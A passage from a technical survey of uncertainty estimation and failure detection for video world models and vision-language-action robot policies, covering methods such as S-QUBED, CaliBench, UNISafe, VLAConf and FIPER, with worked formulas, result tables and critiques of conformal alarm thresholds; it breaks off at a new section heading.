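The signals so far apply to a patch, a frame or a step. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, who also worked on C3, estimated uncertainty about a whole video generated from a written prompt. Their method, S-QUBED, asks a language model for ten more specific versions of the prompt and generates ten videos for each. For "a cat doing something", one version might describe a cat licking its paws. S-QUBED then measures the spread among the specific prompts and the spread among the videos for each prompt, and adds them:

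$$h(V\mid \ell) = h(Z\mid \ell) + h(V\mid Z).$$

Here $h$ is entropy, $\ell$ is the original prompt, $Z$ is a specific version of it, and $V$ is a video. The first term on the right represents vagueness in the prompt, which the researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. They treat the second term as epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that a model that knows what the prompt describes should produce similar videos.

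The right-hand side is strictly the joint entropy of the prompt and video, which equals the entropy of the video alone only if the specific prompt can be determined from each video. The second term can also include genuine randomness. Given a detailed description of a coin toss, a perfect video model should produce heads in some videos and tails in others, and S-QUBED would count that variation as a lack of knowledge.

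Tests of S-QUBED used the video model Cosmos-Predict2 with prompts from two large video collections, and measured accuracy with CLIP, a network that compares the meaning of two videos. Total uncertainty was negatively correlated with accuracy at the 99% confidence level on Panda-70M, but only at the 89.9% level on VidGen-1M. Panda-70M's prompts range more widely from vague to specific, which may make the relationship easier to detect. For epistemic uncertainty alone, the levels were 98.3% on Panda-70M and 91.7% on VidGen-1M. These levels show how unlikely the correlations are to be due to chance, not how strong they are.

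The paper calls this result calibration, but in a different sense. ECE requires each prediction to be right or wrong, and a video can be partly accurate, so the paper tests whether accuracy falls as uncertainty rises. An operator could use such a score to rank videos but not to estimate the probability of error. The method also requires generating 100 videos per prompt, which is far too slow for a robot that has to react to each new frame.

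### Random outcomes and confidence in one prediction

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video models produce the right mixture of outcomes, which is a separate question from whether a model's confidence in one video is accurate. It uses nine scenes whose true odds are known or can be simulated, such as a rolled die, a roulette wheel, and a ball dropping through rows of pegs. It runs each of six models 32 times from the same starting picture and prompt, changing only the random seed, and uses a vision-language model to identify the outcome of each video.

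The researchers first counted how many videos had a readable outcome. They then compared the observed frequencies $\hat p_i$ with the true probabilities $p_i$, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat p_i-p_i|.$$

This distance is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. Veo 3.1 produced the same die face in all 32 videos, so its distance was $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{5}{6}+5\times\frac{1}{6}\right)=0.83$, the worst possible score for a fair die.

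Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough readable videos to test, 28 differed significantly from the true odds. The other 16 are inconclusive, because 32 videos can reveal only large differences. An overall score combines unreadable videos with wrong frequencies, and a perfect simulator would score about zero. Scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.65. Performance also varied greatly between scenes. The model HappyHorse, for example, sent a ball left and right equally often at a fork but was almost as bad as Veo at rolling a die.

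The die shows how one kind of calibration can hold without the other. Suppose a perfect simulator generates one video of a roll, and an engineer compares it with one real roll. The faces will match only one time in six, so a calibrated confidence in that match is 17%, even though more training could not improve the simulator. A model that always shows a four will also match one time in six. A probe attached to that model could report 17% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, although the model assigns the wrong probability to every face.

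Collapsed outcomes also undermine signals based on random seeds. Veo's die rolls all showed the same face, which looks like certainty, while a perfect simulator's rolls would vary widely. Variance across seeds therefore works as a warning only where the true outcome is nearly fixed, as in many of Hansen and Wang's simulated tasks.

The problem matters when engineers use video models to test robot policies. In the blog post *Introducing CaliBench*, Sadeghi (2026) warns that a simulator that shows only the most likely outcome will hide rare and dangerous ones. If a pot slips in one real attempt out of ten but never in the generated videos, the policy will look safe. Seo, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has developed a method called StressDream that steers a video model towards plausible but harmful outcomes, so engineers don't have to wait for one to appear by chance. CaliBench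 tested general video models on dice and roulette wheels, so models trained on robot motions may do better or worse.

### Safety filters that act on uncertainty

A safety filter checks each action that a policy or a human operator proposes and replaces it if it seems likely to lead to a failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a filter called UNISafe that works in a world model's latent space. A learned function $\ell(z)$ is positive for safe states and negative for failures. Leaving out a discount factor, the filter computes

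$$V(z)=\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\bigr\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. A negative $V$ means that the robot will fail even if it takes the best available actions from now on. The filter lets a proposed action through if the resulting state has a value above a small margin, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it can find.

Such a filter can be fooled by hallucinations. In one example, the researchers trained a world model of a small simulated car without showing it what happens inside a forbidden zone. When the imagined car entered the zone, the model moved it instantly to a safe place, and the filter judged the route acceptable. UNISafe therefore treats uncertainty above a threshold $\epsilon$ as another kind of failure, by replacing $\ell(z)$ with

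$$\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $u$ is the ensemble's uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The threshold comes from familiar trajectories. Because this penalty is part of $V$, the filter can turn the robot away several steps before the world model becomes unreliable.

Seo and colleagues did not use the simple spread of the models' averages. With limited data, noisy motions can also pull those averages apart, so they used a measure that takes the predicted randomness into account, called the Jensen–Rényi divergence. For two models with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages a distance $d$ apart, it works out as

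$$u=-\ln\frac{1+e^{-d^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}.$$

A gap of 2 cm gives an uncertainty of 0.38 if $\sigma$ is 1 cm, but only 0.03 if $\sigma$ is 4 cm. The epistemic term in the variance formula would be the same in both cases.

The filters were compared across 1,000 random starting positions in a simulated task where an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

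| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and spread of averages | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The spread of averages prevented slightly more failures, but it interrupted the robot so often that more than a quarter of attempts ran out of time. The Jensen–Rényi version had the highest success rate. On a real arm playing Jenga, UNISafe also reduced collapses when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had previously knocked the tower over.

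The filter's inputs matter as much as its formula. In the car simulation, a detector that used only predicted states wrongly accepted or rejected far more situations than one that also used the action, because the hallucinated states looked familiar and only the transition leading to them was strange. Moving the threshold by 0.3 in one direction lowered the balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for safe and unsafe states) from 0.94 to 0.71.

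Khan and Šiljak list this filter among the methods that rely on ensemble disagreement, but they did not test it. Its models predict variances as well as averages, and its encoder is not the frozen one used in Push-T, so it might respond differently to a slippery floor. It is also unclear whether the filter would suit changed kitchens, because Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions appear during the task. Those assumptions exclude changes such as a skeleton in the background or a different lamp.

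## Confidence estimates from the robot policy itself

A monitor that relies on a world model needs a second large network alongside the policy, but some policies already calculate probabilities that could serve as a warning. OpenVLA, for example, assigns a probability to each of 256 options for every action token before selecting one.

### Averaging the probabilities of action tokens

Zollo and Zemel combine these probabilities into a single confidence. If $p_d$ is the probability of the token that the policy selected for dimension $d$ of the motion, the confidence is the average over all $D$ dimensions:

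$$c=\frac{p_1+p_2+\dots+p_D}{D}.$$

If a policy reaching for a pot gives its seven selected tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.99, its confidence is their average, 0.87. Zollo and Zemel treat this number as an estimate of the probability that the robot will complete the whole task.

The policy's confidence is only a proxy for its chance of success, because training taught it to predict the demonstrator's next motion, not the outcome of the task. Confidence and success often go together, since a familiar scene tends to produce both a sharp prediction and a successful attempt, but a policy can also be unsure about a choice that doesn't matter. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) give the example of demonstrators who open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm is moving. A policy that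 imitates them perfectly will be unsure of its gripper token, although the choice has no effect on the task. Conversely, after an irreversible mistake such as knocking a pot onto the floor, the robot can no longer succeed, but the policy may still be almost certain of its next small movement.

Zollo and Zemel tested the proxy on 22 combinations of model and task suite. Four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) each attempted four LIBERO suites, and two compressed versions of OpenVLA attempted three of them. Each suite had 500 trials. The main results use the confidence before the arm moves.

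The ECE ranged from 0.046, for MolmoAct on the suite that varies objects, to 0.381, for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. OpenVLA completed 53.2% of the long tasks, and its confidence had a Brier score of 0.398. A monitor that always output 53.2% would have scored 0.249. Based on the published success rates, a monitor that always output the success rate for each combination would have had a better Brier score in all 22. This comparison favours the constant monitor, because nobody knows the success rate before running the trials. Even so, an operator should not read the raw average as a probability of success.

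For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the ECE tended to be lower on suites where the robot failed less often. The pattern was less clear for UniVLA and NORA. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the patterns differ because the first two models have tokens for individual dimensions of the motion, while the other two use compressed codes that a decoder turns into motion.

### Confidence during the task

The researchers also tracked the confidence of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version during the task. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. The gap between average confidence in successful and failed attempts was also widest near the middle. Early on, there is little evidence of how the attempt is going. Near the end, a policy can assign high confidence to its next motion even though the attempt has already failed.

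In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through and stayed low, and the robot knocked the bottle over. In another attempt, confidence fell below the alarm level during the grasp, but the robot still succeeded.

An operator could not apply the halfway result directly, because nobody knows when an attempt is halfway through until it ends. LIBERO stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds but lets a failing one run until a time limit, so the midpoint of a failed attempt can come much later than the midpoint of a successful one.

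### Rewording the instruction and scaling each dimension

One way to improve the policy's confidence estimates is to give it the same instruction in different words. Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction 20 times, for example by replacing "pick up" with "grasp" or "lift". They averaged the policy's confidence across the 20 new versions, while the robot acted on the original wording.

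| Model and suite | ECE, original wording | ECE, 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 |

The ECE fell by about 40% in the two best cases but hardly changed for models other than OpenVLA. The Brier score improved much less, by about 3% to 4% for OpenVLA. The confidence estimates therefore improved mainly in matching the overall success rate, and less in identifying the attempts that would fail.

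The rewordings often changed the motion OpenVLA predicted, though usually only slightly. All six tokens for the arm's movement matched the original in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite. The averaged confidence therefore partly describes motions that the robot never makes. The method can also be slow. *VLAConf* reports 713 milliseconds per estimate for its own implementation of the prompt ensemble, compared with 65 milliseconds for a single average of token probabilities.

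Some dimensions of a motion are better calibrated than others. Almost every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, for example, while a large turn of the wrist may be rare. Zollo and Zemel found that the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and that no dimension was consistently the best or worst. They therefore replaced ordinary Platt scaling, which adjusts the averaged confidence, with a separate adjustment for each dimension:

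$$c'=\frac{\sigma(\alpha_1 p_1+\beta_1)+\dots+\sigma(\alpha_D p_D+\beta_D)}{D}.$$

They fitted $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ on 100 trials and tested them on the other 400, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. Separate scaling consistently gave a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases.

None of these experiments tested a visual shift. The policies attempted simulated tasks on which their developers had already fine-tuned them, with the usual backgrounds, lighting and objects. Zollo and Zemel suggest testing lighting changes and random distractors in future work.

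### Learning confidence from how attempts end

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues dealt with the proxy problem by training on outcomes. They recorded which attempts succeeded and trained a small network to turn the token probabilities so far, $h_t$, into a probability of success, $f(h_t)$. They measured the Brier score at each point in the attempt. This score is lowest when $f(h_t)$ equals the true chance of success given $h_t$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this chance a value function and have long used temporal-difference learning to estimate it.

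Ordinary training moves every confidence in an attempt towards the final outcome, $y$. Temporal-difference training moves each confidence towards the next one, and only the last towards the outcome:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\bigr)^2+\bigl(f(h_T)-y\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time once it has a firm grip on the pot, but this time it drops the pot. Ordinary training moves all the earlier confidences towards zero. Temporal-difference training moves the confidences before the grip towards about 0.9, the confidence once the pot is in the gripper, so one unlucky attempt affects the earlier estimates less. But an error in a later confidence can spread to earlier ones.

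The table shows results for tasks that the small network had not seen in training. The first AUROC column uses the raw token log-probabilities averaged over the dimensions, and the remaining columns use networks trained on outcomes.

| Policy and setting | AUROC, raw average | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, temporal-difference | Brier, ordinary training | Brier, temporal-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
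| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

The raw averages separated failures from successes no better than guessing. This is compatible with the low ECEs that Zollo and Zemel found on some suites, since good calibration does not guarantee good failure detection.

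The WidowX result is the strongest evidence for the new training method, because all of those attempts lasted 50 steps and their length could not reveal the outcome. Length can reveal the outcome in LIBERO, so the researchers calculated the AUROC using only the steps up to the length of each task's shortest attempt. They measured the Brier score at fractions of each attempt's final length, so that score may still benefit from information about length. For UniVLA, which succeeded 90.6% of the time, always reporting that rate would give a Brier score of about 0.085, better than either network's.

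The method also works with policies that have no token probabilities, if engineers can read their internal features. For the policy π0, temporal-difference training lowered the Brier score of SAFE, an existing failure detector, from 0.172 to 0.097 on new tasks and raised its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83. With OpenVLA's features in LIBERO, however, the AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

The new tasks took place in the same setting as the training tasks, so the results don't show how the method handles a changed background or lamp. The method failed under a much larger change. When the researchers applied a network trained on OpenVLA's simulated attempts to the real WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50% every time.

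### Counting familiar states

Many newer policies, including π0.5, generate continuous actions by flow matching. The policy starts with random noise and moves it step by step along a learned velocity until it becomes a short sequence of motions. This process doesn't output probabilities that could be averaged into a confidence estimate.

VLAConf instead estimates how often the policy's internal state occurred in successful demonstrations. For each step of each demonstration, it generates 64 random labels, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. It then trains a small network to predict these labels from the policy's features while keeping the policy frozen.

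Nothing in the features predicts a coin flip, so the best the network can do for a state that occurs $n$ times is to output the average of its $n$ sets of labels. If the state occurs only once, the network can memorise the labels, and its outputs are all +1 or −1. If the state occurs many times, the positive and negative labels mostly cancel out. The expected average square of the $d$ outputs, written together as $q$, is

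$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\|q\|^2\right]=\frac{1}{n}.$$

A state that occurs four times gets a score of about 0.25, and one that occurs 100 times gets about 0.01, so high scores indicate unfamiliar states. Two camera images are never identical, so the network has to treat similar states as repeats. The formula does not cover a state unlike any in the demonstrations, such as a gripper wrapped in a towel, so its score may not be high.

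The network also receives the step number, because the same state can be normal at one stage and alarming at another. An open gripper is expected before a grasp, but it is a bad sign after the robot should have lifted the pot. VLAConf combines the scores so far into a single number $u_t$, by taking their average or their maximum. Platt scaling, fitted on a small set of successful and failed attempts, then turns it into a probability of success:

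$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(-\alpha u_t+\beta),\qquad \alpha\ge 0.$$

On the standard LIBERO suites with π0.5, VLAConf had an AUROC of 0.876 for detecting failures, compared with 0.731 for a logistic regression trained on the same kind of features. VLAConf's ECE was 0.062, while a monitor that always reported the average success rate had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.5.

### VLAConf under changed conditions

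*VLAConf* also reports tests on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. The table gives Brier scores for OpenVLA-OFT. For comparison, the third column shows the score, $p(1-p)$, of a monitor that always reports the success rate $p$ for that kind of change.

| Kind of change | Success rate | Success rate alone | VLAConf, before moving | VLAConf, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO: objects | 64.7% | 0.228 | 0.226 | 0.050 |
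| LIBERO-PRO: positions | 56.5% | 0.246 | 0.241 | 0.051 |
| LIBERO-PRO: wording | 77.9% | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.076 |
| LIBERO-PRO: task | 2.4% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| LIBERO-Plus: object layout | 49.7% | 0.250 | 0.242 | 0.034 |
| LIBERO-Plus: camera | 3.2% | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| LIBERO-Plus: starting pose | 12.2% | 0.107 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| LIBERO-Plus: instruction | 71.5% | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.031 |
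| LIBERO-Plus: light | 34.6% | 0.226 | 0.232 | 0.035 |
| LIBERO-Plus: background | 50.1% | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.061 |
| LIBERO-Plus: image noise | 17.1% | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.023 |

Before the arm moved, VLAConf did about as well as reporting the success rate. The same was true for π0.5. The initial confidence estimate therefore barely helped an operator predict which attempts under a given change would fail.

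The halfway scores are far better, but part of the improvement probably comes from how *VLAConf* defines halfway. For a successful attempt, it is half the time to the first success. An attempt that succeeds at step 100 is scored at step 50, while a failure that runs to a limit of 300 steps may be scored at step 150. The network receives the step number, and the reported results use the highest score so far, which can only rise as an attempt continues. Both could reveal which attempts were failing. A robot in use could not choose the halfway step this way, and *VLAConf* describes these results as retrospective.

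The ECE was low throughout. Across the two policies and two benchmarks, its average over the kinds of change ranged from 0.019 to 0.029 before the arm moved and from 0.020 to 0.043 halfway through. But the researchers had refitted VLAConf's Platt scaling for each shifted suite, using attempts labelled as successes or failures under the new conditions. The results therefore don't show how much calibration would drop if a laboratory changed its lighting and kept the old settings.

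Refitting also did not remove every problem. Background changes had the highest halfway ECE for OpenVLA-OFT, at 0.106. (This version of the policy completed only half of its tasks with new backgrounds, while Fei and colleagues measured 92.4%, so the two studies probably used differently trained versions.)

On a real Franka arm, VLAConf had an average ECE of 0.104 over three tasks: placing a cup, putting a toy duck in a cooker and folding a towel. On each task, its Brier score was slightly worse than always predicting the task's success rate would have given, even without a deliberate change to the scene.

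### Why different samples need not mean doubt

Another way to estimate a flow-matching policy's confidence is to run it several times with different starting noise and measure how much the actions vary. This variation is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. If a pot has two handles, a well-trained policy might reach for the left one in half the samples and the right one in the rest, so the actions would vary widely even though either would work. *LM-X* (2026) notes that this variation does not distinguish valid alternatives from truly unpredictable control. It instead trains a policy to predict the variance of its own velocity, but acknowledges that this variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty or certify that the robot is safe in an unfamiliar scene.

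*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) measures how strongly nearby paths converge as the noise turns into an action. Once one sample has started towards the left handle, the paths around it may converge tightly even though the samples as a whole are still split between the handles. The measure shows where a particular action is ambiguous, but because it uses only one set of weights, it cannot show whether another model trained on the same recordings would have chosen differently.

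### Small changes to the policy's weights

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep the starting noise fixed and change the policy instead. Their method, PFD, adds small random changes to some of its weight matrices. As in an ensemble, disagreement among the altered versions suggests an unfamiliar scene. The changed matrix is

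$$W^{(k)}=W_0+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}A^{(k)}\bigl(B^{(k)}\bigr)^{\top},$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $d_{\text{in}}$ is its number of inputs, $\sigma$ sets the size of the change, and $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow matrices of random numbers. Each has 64 columns, so the change has a rank of at most 64. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, this takes about 262,000 random numbers instead of 4.2 million.

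Lee and Har compared five versions of π0.5, the original and four altered copies. At each decision, they calculated the variance of the five proposed actions and averaged it over the last five decisions. The robot always carried out the original policy's action.

They tested the method on 6,000 attempts from LIBERO-PRO, 500 for each of 12 suites with changed positions, surroundings or object properties such as colour, texture and size. They compared it with the variance of ordinary action samples, the entropy of the sampled arm positions, and two measures of how unfamiliar the features were. The first measure was the distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features. The second, random network distillation, trains a network to copy the outputs of a random network on familiar features and treats a large copying error as a sign of novelty. The table shows the AUROC for detecting failures,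 averaged over the four suites of each type.

| Type of change | PFD | Action samples | Position entropy | Random network distillation | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Surroundings | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Objects | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| All 12 suites | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

PFD had a higher AUROC than action samples in every suite. Position entropy did better when the surroundings changed, the test closest to a new background. Each attempt's score was its highest value at any step, so failures that ran to the time limit had more chances to get a high score. This may have raised the AUROCs, although it applied to all the methods.

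PFD did worst on the Object suite with changed positions, where π0.5 completed only 21.0% of its tasks. Its AUROC was 0.640, compared with 0.484 for action samples and 0.369 for feature distance. A value below 0.5 means successful attempts tended to look more suspicious than failures. PFD may have done poorly because π0.5 had memorised where the objects usually stood. Small changes to the weights might then produce five policies that all reach for the same wrong place, much as the Push-T predictors agreed about the slippery floor.

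Lee and Har describe the method as training-free, but engineers still have to choose $\sigma$, and they need examples of failures to choose it well. The best $\sigma$ was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation, 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT, and 0.1 for a π0.5 policy on a real arm. On the real arm, the AUROC fell from 0.75 at the best $\sigma$ to 0.40 at a $\sigma$ of 0.3.

The real arm had learned to put a green cup in a box and was tested with a black one. Over 30 successes and 20 failures, PFD had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.803 for action samples and 0.948 for random network distillation, a novelty detector. Every test used the black cup, so its colour alone could not separate the failures from the successes. The novelty detector must have responded to something else, perhaps unusual arm positions. With only 20 failures, the gap between PFD and action samples could easily be due to chance.

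### Ensembles of flow-based policies

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) use a small ensemble instead of random changes. Training several large policies from scratch would take too much compute, so they fine-tune the same pretrained policy twice, with the training data in a different order each time.

They compare the velocities that the two copies predict on the way from noise to action. This avoids the problem of the two handles. Two identical policies may choose different handles because they start from different noise, but they give the same velocity when they start from the same point. Römer and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the difference between the two distributions of actions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

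$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^1\|p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|u_s^1(x_s)-u_s^2(x_s)\|^2\,ds.$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action), $x_s$ is a partly formed action from the first policy, and $u_s^1$ and $u_s^2$ are the two velocities. The weight on a disagreement grows as the action takes shape, from 1 at $s=0.5$ to 9 at $s=0.9$. The software approximates the integral with a sum over ten steps.

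The researchers first tested whether tasks with more disagreement at the start had lower success rates. The rank correlation between disagreement and success rate was −0.71, −0.53 and −0.44 for three policies on long LIBERO tasks. They call this calibration, but the correlation measures only how well disagreement ranks the tasks by success rate, and the disagreement score is not a probability.

When used to detect failures during a task, disagreement had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for failures and successes) of 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus and 0.73 on a real Franka arm with new objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan. Its average over these tests and Push-T was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative.

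The ensemble's advantage over novelty detectors, which flag unfamiliar observations, came mostly from fewer false alarms. The ensemble would have interrupted 19% of the attempts that were going to succeed, compared with 42% and 46% for two novelty detectors.

On the real arm, the two-copy ensemble added 89 milliseconds to each decision, which then took about 1.5 times as long as with the policy alone. Four copies raised the balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78 but added 251 milliseconds. A faster version of the two-copy calculation reached 0.70 and added 32 milliseconds. Replacing the second copy with randomly altered weights gave 0.68 and added 29 milliseconds. A laboratory that can't train or store a second policy would therefore lose only a little accuracy in this test, although the alteration was simpler than Lee and Har's.

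## Setting an alarm threshold that survives a changed scene

Stopping a robot when its uncertainty score gets too high requires an alarm threshold. Engineers usually run the robot many times and choose a threshold that few of the successful attempts reach. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing this threshold with a guarantee about false alarms.

### Choosing a threshold from successful runs

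Suppose a laboratory has 50 successful rollouts and wants at most 10% of future successes to set off the alarm. The engineers record the highest score in each rollout, sort the 50 peaks, and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold. With $n$ successes and a false-alarm target of $\alpha$, the rule that Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give for this method is

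$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 51\times 0.9\rceil=46,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The alarm goes off when a score exceeds the 46th smallest peak.

This works because, if all the runs took place under the same conditions, the peak of a new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when ranked with the 50 old peaks. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top five, and the chance of that is 5/51, or 9.8%.

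The argument works for any score, whatever its distribution, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 51 runs is equally likely. Independent attempts by the same policy in the same kitchen satisfy this condition.

A 5% target needs at least 19 successes. With 10, $k$ is 11, but there are only 10 peaks, so the rule cannot set a threshold. The guarantee also holds on average over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have collected, not for each one. With 50 successes and a 10% target, a single threshold's true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a rate of 6% or 14% would not be unusual.

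The guarantee does not cover missed failures. A score made of random numbers would meet the 10% target but catch only about 10% of failures.

### How a new lamp breaks the guarantee

In this invented example, the 46th smallest peak under a white lamp is 0.62. The laboratory then fits a red lamp, which raises every score by 0.15, but all of these runs still succeed.

| Peak score under the white lamp | Successful runs | Alarm under white | Alarm under red |
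|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.32 | 12 | No | No |
| 0.33 to 0.47 | 18 | No | No |
| 0.48 to 0.62 | 16 | No | Yes |
| 0.63 to 0.70 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The share of successful runs that set off the alarm rises from 8% to 40%. If the scores of failed runs also rise by 0.15, the AUROC stays the same. A threshold of 0.77 would fix the alarm, but the engineers would have to record successful runs under the red lamp to find that number.

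A change can also lower the scores, as the slippery floor lowered ensemble disagreement in Push-T. False alarms then become rarer, so the limit on them still holds, but the alarm misses more failures.

A score above the threshold is evidence only that a run differs from the successful runs used for calibration. The cause could be a failing robot or a change in the scene, such as a red lamp.

### Thresholds that change during a task

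Many scores rise and fall with the stage of the task. Suppose a score normally reaches 0.6 while the robot grasps a pot but stays below 0.2 while it carries the pot. A constant threshold of 0.62 would miss a jump to 0.5 during the carrying stage.

Setting a separate threshold at each step, at the 90th percentile of the successful runs' scores, can cause false alarms in far more than 10% of successful runs, because every step gives a run another 10% chance of one. Over 30 independent steps, 96% of successful runs would set off the alarm at least once. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real rate would be lower.

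Functional conformal prediction avoids the problem by counting each run once, at its worst moment. Engineers use some of the successful runs to calculate the average score $\mu_t$ and the typical spread $s_t$ at each step. For every remaining run $i$, they find the largest deviation,

$$D_i=\max_t \frac{\text{score}_{i,t}-\mu_t}{s_t},$$

and apply the ranking rule to these deviations to get a single number, $q$. The threshold at step $t$ is then $\mu_t+q\,s_t$. It follows the normal course of the task, and the false-alarm limit covers the whole run.

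This threshold depends on the step number, so it can be wrong if the robot's pace changes. A robot that hesitates in an unfamiliar scene may still be grasping the pot when the threshold has already dropped to the level for carrying it.

### Detectors that learn only from successes

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses thresholds of this kind in FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful attempts. It takes camera images and the robot's state as input, and some versions also take the planned actions. In the most consistent version, a network learns to turn observations from successful attempts into random noise that follows a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce noise values that are too large, so the score is the sum of their squares.

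The best version in each test had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. Picking the best version after seeing the results makes both figures somewhat optimistic.

In simulation, thresholds from familiar scenes still worked well when the researchers moved a camera up by 10 cm during the task. On the real robot, which had to fold a towel, the researchers either crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or used a green towel when the robot had trained only on white and grey ones. Most versions of the detector got worse there with thresholds from familiar scenes, and some flagged nearly every successful attempt.

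Xu and colleagues got better results by calibrating a separate threshold for each setting on successful runs from that setting. They also noticed that successes in the changed scenes were often slow and jerky, and suggested that some should perhaps count as failures. Some of the false alarms may therefore have reflected a real decline in performance that the success label didn't capture.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which reduces false alarms by combining two signals. The first uses random network distillation on the policy's own image features to detect unfamiliar observations. The second is the entropy of the gripper positions in a batch of sampled actions. Entropy stays low if the samples form a few tight groups, such as one for each handle of a pot, and rises if they scatter. FIPER adds up each signal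 over recent steps and sounds the alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

FIPER needs no failed runs for training. The researchers used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. Most of the changes they tested were to the objects, such as block size or a rope's starting shape, and none were to the lamps or background. FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect's noise-based score.

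The table compares an alarm that needs both signals with one that needs either. The targets for false alarms ranged from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm needs | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals | Functional conformal | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals | Constant conformal | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal | Separate percentile at each step | 100% | 95% |
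| Either signal | Functional conformal | 98% | 82% |
| Either signal | Constant conformal | 93% | 57% |

FIPER's main results use the separate percentiles, which caught the most failures early but have no guarantee. The two conformal thresholds have a guarantee, but their false alarm rates also exceeded their targets. An alarm that either signal can trigger should go off at most twice as often as the more sensitive signal alone. With the functional thresholds, the alarm went off in 82% of successful runs, so the more sensitive signal must have crossed its threshold in at least 41% of them.

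Part of the explanation is that the test included successes with changed objects, which the guarantee does not cover. Another part may be that Römer and colleagues trained the novelty network on the same runs they used for calibration. The network had already learned to give those runs low scores, so a new run would tend to score higher even in an unchanged scene. They trained FIPER without failures, but its settings still depended on failures because they chose the type of threshold and the number of recent steps by comparing results across the test tasks.

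### A detector that also learns from failures

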